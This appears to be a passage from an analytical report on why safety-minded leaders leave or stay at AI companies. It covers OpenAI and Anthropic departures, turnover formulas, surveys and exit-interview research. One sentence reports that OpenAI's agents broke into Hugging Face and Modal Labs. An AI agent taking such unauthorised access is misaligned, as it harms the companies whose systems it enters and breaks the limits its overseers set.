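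All seven founders stayed, although this is the kind of decision that should make safety-minded leaders resign. Mrinank Sharma resigned two weeks before the new policy took effect, but his letter didn't mention the policy. Jacob Coxon left in September, but he was an individual researcher rather than a leader.

One explanation is that the founders made the decision themselves. They control a majority of the votes, and several run the work that a worried employee would want to influence. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is responsible for evaluating models and reducing their risks, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). Sam McCandlish oversees policies meant to make the technology less dangerous. A founder who thinks the company is moving too fast may be able to persuade the other six, who have known him for years. Leike, by contrast, had to persuade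 a chief executive whose priorities he had disputed for some time.

If this is right, release pressure pushes leaders out only when the people who object have no power over the decision or no longer trust whoever makes it. The founders had also already left one company together over such a dispute, so they are an unusually like-minded group. Their staying is weak evidence of whether a vice-president hired in 2025 would stay after losing an argument.

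Wealth is a rival explanation, though it could work in either direction. The Wall Street Journal expected each founder to hold about $18 billion in shares after the flotation, even after selling $250 million worth, as Mint's *Who are Anthropic's seven founders who became multibillionaires* relayed. Before the listing, they had good reason to stay and make it succeed. Now they could leave and never work again. At xAI, founders left soon after a deal made their shares more valuable, and the same test for Anthropic has only just begun. (Tom Blomfield, who joined Anthropic in July to work on computing, had left by 25 November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026), but one short stay is not a trend.)

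Anthropic differs from OpenAI in many other ways. SignalFire credited Anthropic's retention to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and a lack of office politics, and pointed out that engineers like to work on products they admire. It didn't test any of these explanations. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, so even he doesn't seem to think everyone is there because of the company's reputation for safety.

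### Safety staff inside OpenAI

Comparing safety staff with other staff at the same company avoids many of these problems, because both groups have the same chief executive and hold the same kind of shares. If disputes over safety drive people out, safety staff should leave at a higher rate than other staff.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He told Goldman that the exits were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He thought OpenAI was pushing aside people who focused on safety and that its communications and lobbying staff had too much influence over what researchers could publish, but he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and didn't offer a different number.

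The estimate comes from a critic who no longer worked there, and it depends on whom he counted as safety staff. It is probably close, because Goldman could name ten of the people who left. Most were individual researchers, so their exits are only indirect evidence about leaders.

OpenAI has changed who leads its preparedness work several times. It created the preparedness team in late 2023 to watch for catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Aleksander Madry was the team's first head, until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela followed him and left the job in spring 2025 to work on healthcare as an intern. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and put decisions about safeguards under an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, with a new chair each year. In February 2026 it hired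 Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness.

Two heads in less than two years is fast turnover for a job like this, but neither man is known to have left it in protest, and both stayed at the company for some time afterwards. The instability could still have made OpenAI less safe. One former senior employee found Madry's reassignment especially alarming because, at one point, he had been the only safety leader there with any real power. That concern is about the effects of turnover, and it would be just as serious if he had left the role for a promotion.

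### The excess share

Suppose we knew how many safety leaders and how many other leaders left a company in a year. We could then estimate what share of the safety leaders' exits was out of the ordinary. Call the exit rate of safety leaders r1 and the exit rate of other leaders r0. The excess share is

(r1 − r0) / r1

The other leaders' exit rate serves as the base rate, and the formula gives the share of the safety leaders' exits above it.

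In a hypothetical company, 6 of 15 safety leaders and 10 of 40 other leaders leave in a year. The turnover rate is 40% for safety leaders (r1) and 25% for other leaders (r0). The difference of 15 percentage points is 37.5% of the safety leaders' rate, so about two of the six safety exits would not have happened at the other leaders' rate.

If two of the six safety leaders who left had stayed, r1 would be 4 out of 15, or 26.7%, and the excess share would fall to about 6%. If a third had stayed, r1 would be 20%, lower than the rate for everyone else, and the excess share would be negative. The substantial effect therefore depends on two people, one of whom might have left because a parent was ill, while the other might have had a title that only some journalists would count as a safety job.

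A real and even smaller example comes from OpenAI, which in 2024 put five employees besides Altman on a new safety and security committee. Madry, Schulman and Weng led safety or alignment work, and the other two were the head of security and the chief scientist. By April 2025 all three safety leaders had left those jobs and the other two were still in theirs, so the formula gives an excess share of 100%. But OpenAI had reassigned Madry, Schulman said he hadn't left because of a lack of support for alignment, and Weng has reportedly decided to return.

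Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of 30 safety researchers left, or 47%, allows a rough calculation with a larger group. SignalFire's two-year retention rate for OpenAI implies that about 18% of staff left each year. Using that as r0 gives an excess share of about 60%. If Kokotajlo overestimated and only 10 left, the share would be about 45%. Both results suggest that something specific to safety researchers was driving many of them out in 2024, and they are some of the best evidence for the theory. But SignalFire's rate covers all kinds of staff over a different period. Safety researchers also had an unusually attractive alternative in Anthropic, which was hiring people with their skills, so the excess includes the effects of both its offers and any dispute.

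The calculation can also give too low a figure. In the invented company, suppose that pressure to release products was exhausting everybody, and that without it only 4 of the 40 other leaders would have left. The right comparison rate would then be 10%, and 75% of the safety exits would be out of the ordinary. The formula still gives 37.5%, because the pressure that drove out the safety leaders also drove out leaders in the comparison group. This is a serious possibility at OpenAI in 2026, where leaders lost projects and executives worked through illness. A low excess share there could mean either that safety leaders had no special reason to leave or that the same pressure was driving out other leaders too.

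Nobody can calculate the share for OpenAI's leaders in 2026. The departures are public, but the company doesn't publish how many safety leaders and how many other leaders it had at the start of the year, so r1 and r0 are unknown.

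## Surveys of technology workers and research on why people quit

Farewell notes, testimony and lists of departures mostly cover people who left. To learn how often disagreements end in resignation, we also need to know about people who disagreed and stayed, and surveys are the easiest way to reach them.

### Doteveryone's survey

The most useful figures come from an online poll of 1,010 technology workers in Britain, reported in *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019). Ipsos MORI ran the poll in February and March 2019 for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology. More than a quarter had seen a decision at work about the design, creation or marketing of a technology that they felt could harm people or society. Of these, 18% had left a company as a result.

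| Group | Saw a harmful decision | Share of those who left over it | Share of the whole group who left over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology workers | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| AI workers | 59% | 27% | 16% |
| Senior managers | 47% | 26% | 12% |

More than four in five of the people who saw a harmful decision therefore stayed, as did nearly three-quarters of those in AI. Of everyone who saw such a decision, about half raised it with colleagues, 47% went to a manager or human resources, 29% told an outside body, and only 10% did nothing.

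The figures for AI workers and senior managers are uncertain because they are based on few departures. Only 53 people in the whole sample had left over a harmful decision, and the report doesn't give the number of AI workers among its 1,010 respondents. If there were 100, about 59 of them saw a harmful decision and 16 of those left, which is the reported 27%. Four more departures would raise that share to 34%, and four fewer would lower it to 20%.

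Two of the results for AI workers are also hard to reconcile. Of those who reported a concern, 93% said it was resolved satisfactorily, so at most 7% of them can have left because it wasn't. Yet 27% of the AI workers who saw a harmful decision left over it. Most of these workers must either have never reported the concern or have left even though the company resolved it, unless they were thinking of different occasions when they answered the two questions.

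Respondents defined harm broadly, including addictive features and jobs lost to automation. One described release pressure, saying a company was "too quick to put the product on the market". Those who had quit were twice as likely as technology workers in general to name revenue and growth targets as the biggest barrier to considering consequences (30% against 15%). But that 30% is only 16 of 53 people, and people who have quit may judge their former employer more harshly afterwards.

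The 16% figure for AI workers is not comparable with the estimate that safety disagreements caused 4% to 25% of OpenAI's senior departures in 2026, because the 16% is a share of workers, apparently counted over their whole careers, while the estimate is a share of one year's departures. Someone who has left five employers, one of them over a harmful decision, counts fully towards the 16%, although the dispute explains only one of her five departures.

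The survey is also seven years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one of staff at the leading AI companies in 2025 or 2026.

### Why objectors stay, and why one left

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software on five continents. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many could do little about them because their position was insecure or their employer rewarded other things. Even fairly powerful engineers often failed to get a problem fixed. We therefore can't assume that people who stay are content, since some can't afford to leave.

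*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes release pressure, based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers resisted advice that was likely to cause delays. Sam (a pseudonym) recalled being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." She said nobody had been hostile to her suggestions. Her colleagues agreed with her about ethics but still didn't act, so she faced plenty of release pressure but hardly any disagreement.

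Ethics staff had better experiences when product teams consulted them early, but the teams often waited until they had trained a model. Employers also judged staff by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and staff had difficulty showing that an ethical improvement helped with either. Frequent reorganisations (one intern had three bosses in three months) broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

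Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to notice it and have to blow the whistle, with nothing to protect him. He thought this put unreasonable pressure on people who were "often not senior enough to be making those decisions". Release pressure was clearly part of his reason for leaving, but the launch he worried about was hypothetical, so we would miss his case if we looked only for a dated decision and an objection made before it.

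Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The 25 who agreed may have been unusually unhappy or unusually secure in their jobs. Their accounts are good evidence of how deadlines wear ethics staff down, but they can't be used to estimate how many leave as a result.

### What 1,300 signatures show

In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. A week before the statement came out, OpenAI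 had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs.

The letter is weak evidence that a thousand people objected to their employers but stayed, because Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it. OpenAI published a supportive reply, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, accepting that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. Altman made a similar remark on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore mostly agreeing with the company's leaders. The letter also asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

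The letter is better evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among people who stay, so the worry can't by itself explain who leaves. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* describes the same problem in research on nurses. It compared exit interviews with a study that followed the same population of hospital nurses over time, and attributed a weakness of the interviews to the lack of a comparison group of nurses who had stayed. For example, if 60% of both the nurses who leave and those who stay complain about night shifts, the shifts probably aren't why the first group left.

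A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", put more pressure on employers. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. These employees had an ethical concern about what their companies might do and tried to influence the decision without resigning.

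### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic account of this choice, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and try voice first. A complaint carries more weight if the person could plausibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain, and the first to go are often those who care most about quality and were most likely to push for improvement.

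A head of safety at an AI company usually has good offers from competitors. Those offers should make managers take her objections more seriously, but they should also make her quicker to stop objecting and leave. If the most worried people leave first, a later survey of the remaining staff would show less dissent even if nothing had improved.

Hirschman also pointed out that exit gives little protection against a harm that reaches everyone. Parents can move their child to a private school, but they still live among people who went to the bad public schools. Similarly, a researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe is no safer after resigning from OpenAI. She has reason to stay if she can influence the company and to leave if she thinks she could do more from outside. The same fear can therefore lead Paul Christiano to join OpenAI's board and David Robinson to quit and write an essay.

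### The event that makes someone quit

Hirschman's theory is less helpful about timing. In 1994 the management researchers Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed that people often quit because of a "shock", an event that makes them think about leaving, and not simply because they have become steadily less satisfied. A shock can be pleasant, such as a job offer, and it needn't have anything to do with work. They described four paths to quitting:

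- A shock sets off a plan the person already had, such as leaving when her shares vest.
- A shock makes her see that the job conflicts with her values or goals, and she leaves without looking for another one.
- A shock makes her compare the job with alternatives, and she leaves for something better.
- There is no shock, and she gradually becomes unhappy enough to go.

Lee, Mitchell and colleagues tested a revised version in 1999 on 229 people who had left large accounting firms, and could assign more than 90% of them to one of the paths. But the paths cover most of the ways anyone could leave a job, and the accountants were describing their decisions afterwards, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

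The model is still useful because it separates the event that triggered a resignation from what had made the person ready to resign. The "code red" memo, for example, may have triggered Jerry Tworek's exit from OpenAI without causing his frustration. Dario Amodei's discovery about the Microsoft deal was a shock, but he stayed for another eighteen months. A row over a launch can similarly be the last event before a resignation without being the main reason for it. Conversely, a safety leader who has been unhappy for two years may leave when a friend offers her a job, and people will then say that she left for the job.

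### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

Several studies have compared the reasons people gave for leaving a job with the reasons they or others gave at another time. The best known is Zarandona and Camuso's *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985). According to the figures management textbooks usually quote, 38% of leavers blamed pay and benefits when they left, and 4% blamed their supervisors. Eighteen months later, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed supervisors. If those figures are right, many people gave money as a polite excuse for leaving a boss they disliked.

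*Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) describes a similar finding by Hinrichs among professional employees in the 1970s. Over three successive years, the reasons managers recorded in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with the answers to questionnaires the company sent out later.

A more careful study, Campion's *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (1991), covered everyone who left a job at a university in 1987. It compared the reasons in their personnel files with the reasons they and their supervisors gave 3 to 15 months later. Dissatisfaction with supervision made up 9.5% of the reasons leavers gave, but only 0.4% of those in the files and 0.3% of those from supervisors. The supervisors may have been unaware of the complaints or unwilling to report complaints about themselves.

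However, leavers and their supervisors agreed on at least one reason in 97.5% of cases, and on all the reasons in 46.6%. The files had room for only one reason, while leavers gave an average of 1.67. This suggests that a stated reason is often true but incomplete. When OpenAI attributes a departure to a new venture and the leaver later mentions a dispute, both may be telling the truth.

Senior people may be especially guarded about their bosses. Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees, 44 of them managers, how fully they would express their feelings in an exit interview, on a scale from 1 (none of them) to 5 (all of them). Managers who felt positive about their immediate supervisor averaged 4.56, and those who felt negative averaged 3.22. The gap was much smaller among other employees, 3.94 against 3.67. The sample was small, and respondents were predicting their behavior, not actually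 leaving. Still, managers have reason to be careful, because they will need references and may meet the same people again.

Employers can be sincerely wrong about why people quit. Johns surveyed 57 Australian personnel staff for *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, and about 90% thought leavers were at least somewhat honest in exit interviews. A consultant's analysis of 19,700 post-exit surveys, reported by eWeek, found that 88% of leavers cited reasons other than pay, while nine in ten managers believed people left for money.

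Most of this research is about forty years old, and none of the academic studies asked about AI safety. The research suggests that farewell statements understate trouble with bosses, which fits Amodei's and Sutskever's later accounts of Altman. It gives little support for concluding that these statements understate safety disagreements to the same degree.

### Did they leave or were they pushed?

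Researchers have struggled to tell whether chief executives resigned or were dismissed, even though few employees attract more press coverage. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) sorted the reasons chief executives had left large American companies into eight categories, including several forms of voluntary and involuntary exit. They compared their classifications with three earlier datasets, because differences in coding can change even basic findings, such as whether poor performance gets a chief executive fired.

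Dismissals "are seldom publicly reported as such", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019), which presents figures from The Conference Board, a business research group. The Conference Board therefore infers dismissals partly from age, counting only executives who leave before 64. The age test would not help identify dismissals at AI companies, because nearly every leader there is younger than 64.

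exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* takes another approach and scores how likely it is that each chief executive was pushed. By its estimate about a third of those who left between 2017 and 2025 were forced out, but the annual figure jumped from 18.7% in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018. It attributes the jump to performance pressure and to less tolerance of misconduct after the MeToo movement. If up to a third of chief executives who leave have been pushed, some of the 12 OpenAI leaders who left in 2026 without a reported reason probably were too.

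Campion argued that quitting and being fired are the two ends of a scale, with many departures in between. Someone may agree to leave before the company fires her, or resign after it gives half her job to somebody else. He measured how voluntary departures were with seven questions, and found that people who left because they were unhappy with their supervisors tended to rate their exits as less voluntary. Brad Lightcap's departure from OpenAI, four months after he lost the chief operating officer's job, probably falls between the two ends. Counting every departure as either quitting or being fired makes such exits look more clear-cut than they were.

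### How often executives and founders leave anyway

Turnover at ordinary companies can provide a rough base rate. About 11.6% of chief executives in the Russell 3000, an index of American listed companies, were replaced each year in 2018 and 2019 (*CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 2021 Edition*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

At that rate, about three of the eleven co-founders Musk recruited for xAI would have left by March 2026, but all eleven had. Three or four of Anthropic's seven founders would have left by November 2026, but none had. Both companies were under heavy pressure to release models, so pressure alone can't explain why xAI lost far more founders than expected and Anthropic far fewer.

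At this rate, 24 departures in eleven months would be normal for OpenAI if it had about 225 comparable leaders. If it had 100, we would expect about 11 departures, leaving 13 to explain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it has. Vice-presidents at technology companies probably change jobs more often than chief executives do, which would make 24 departures less remarkable.

Noam Wasserman (2008), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, studied 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and that fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Investors often replaced founders because the company had succeeded and needed different skills. Dario Amodei is unusual in having led Anthropic through its listing. Wasserman's figures can't be compared directly with the founder departures at xAI, because many of the founders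 he counted lost the chief executive's job but stayed in another role.

Going public can also drive out skilled staff. Shai Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to go public, which reduces the bias from comparing companies that choose to with companies that don't. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. Bernstein studied inventors, not executives, but Anthropic may see the same effect in 2027.

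### Staff who are rich, scarce and committed

These studies mostly covered accountants, nurses, university staff and chief executives of established companies. AI leaders differ from them in ways that could make safety disagreements either more or less important.

Many AI leaders are rich enough to stop working, so the insecurity that keeps unhappy engineers in their jobs shouldn't stop them from quitting. They should therefore be more likely than the workers in Doteveryone's survey to leave over a given disagreement. Leaders with unvested shares have a reason to stay, though, because quitting a few months early could lose them millions.

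They are also scarce, so they don't have to look for other jobs. A recruiter's call is a shock in Lee and Mitchell's sense, and well-known researchers probably get such calls all the time. These calls should raise turnover, whatever people's reasons for leaving. That would make the 11.6% rate for chief executives too low a baseline for an AI company, and using it would exaggerate how many departures need a special explanation.

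Commitment is the hardest difference to judge. Someone who joined OpenAI to make AI safe will take a broken safety promise more seriously than an accountant takes a change in company strategy. But she may put up with more, because she thinks her replacement would care less. Ordinary studies of turnover rarely include people who believe quitting could make a disaster more likely.

Commitment also affects what leavers say. In most industries, people keep quiet because accusing an employer of unethical conduct makes it harder to find work. In AI, a safety researcher who criticises OpenAI may become more attractive to Anthropic or to a charity that funds safety work, as long as she doesn't seem likely to leak secrets. The old finding that leavers hide their complaints may therefore not apply to a head of alignment, though it may still apply to a head of sales, who will want a reference.
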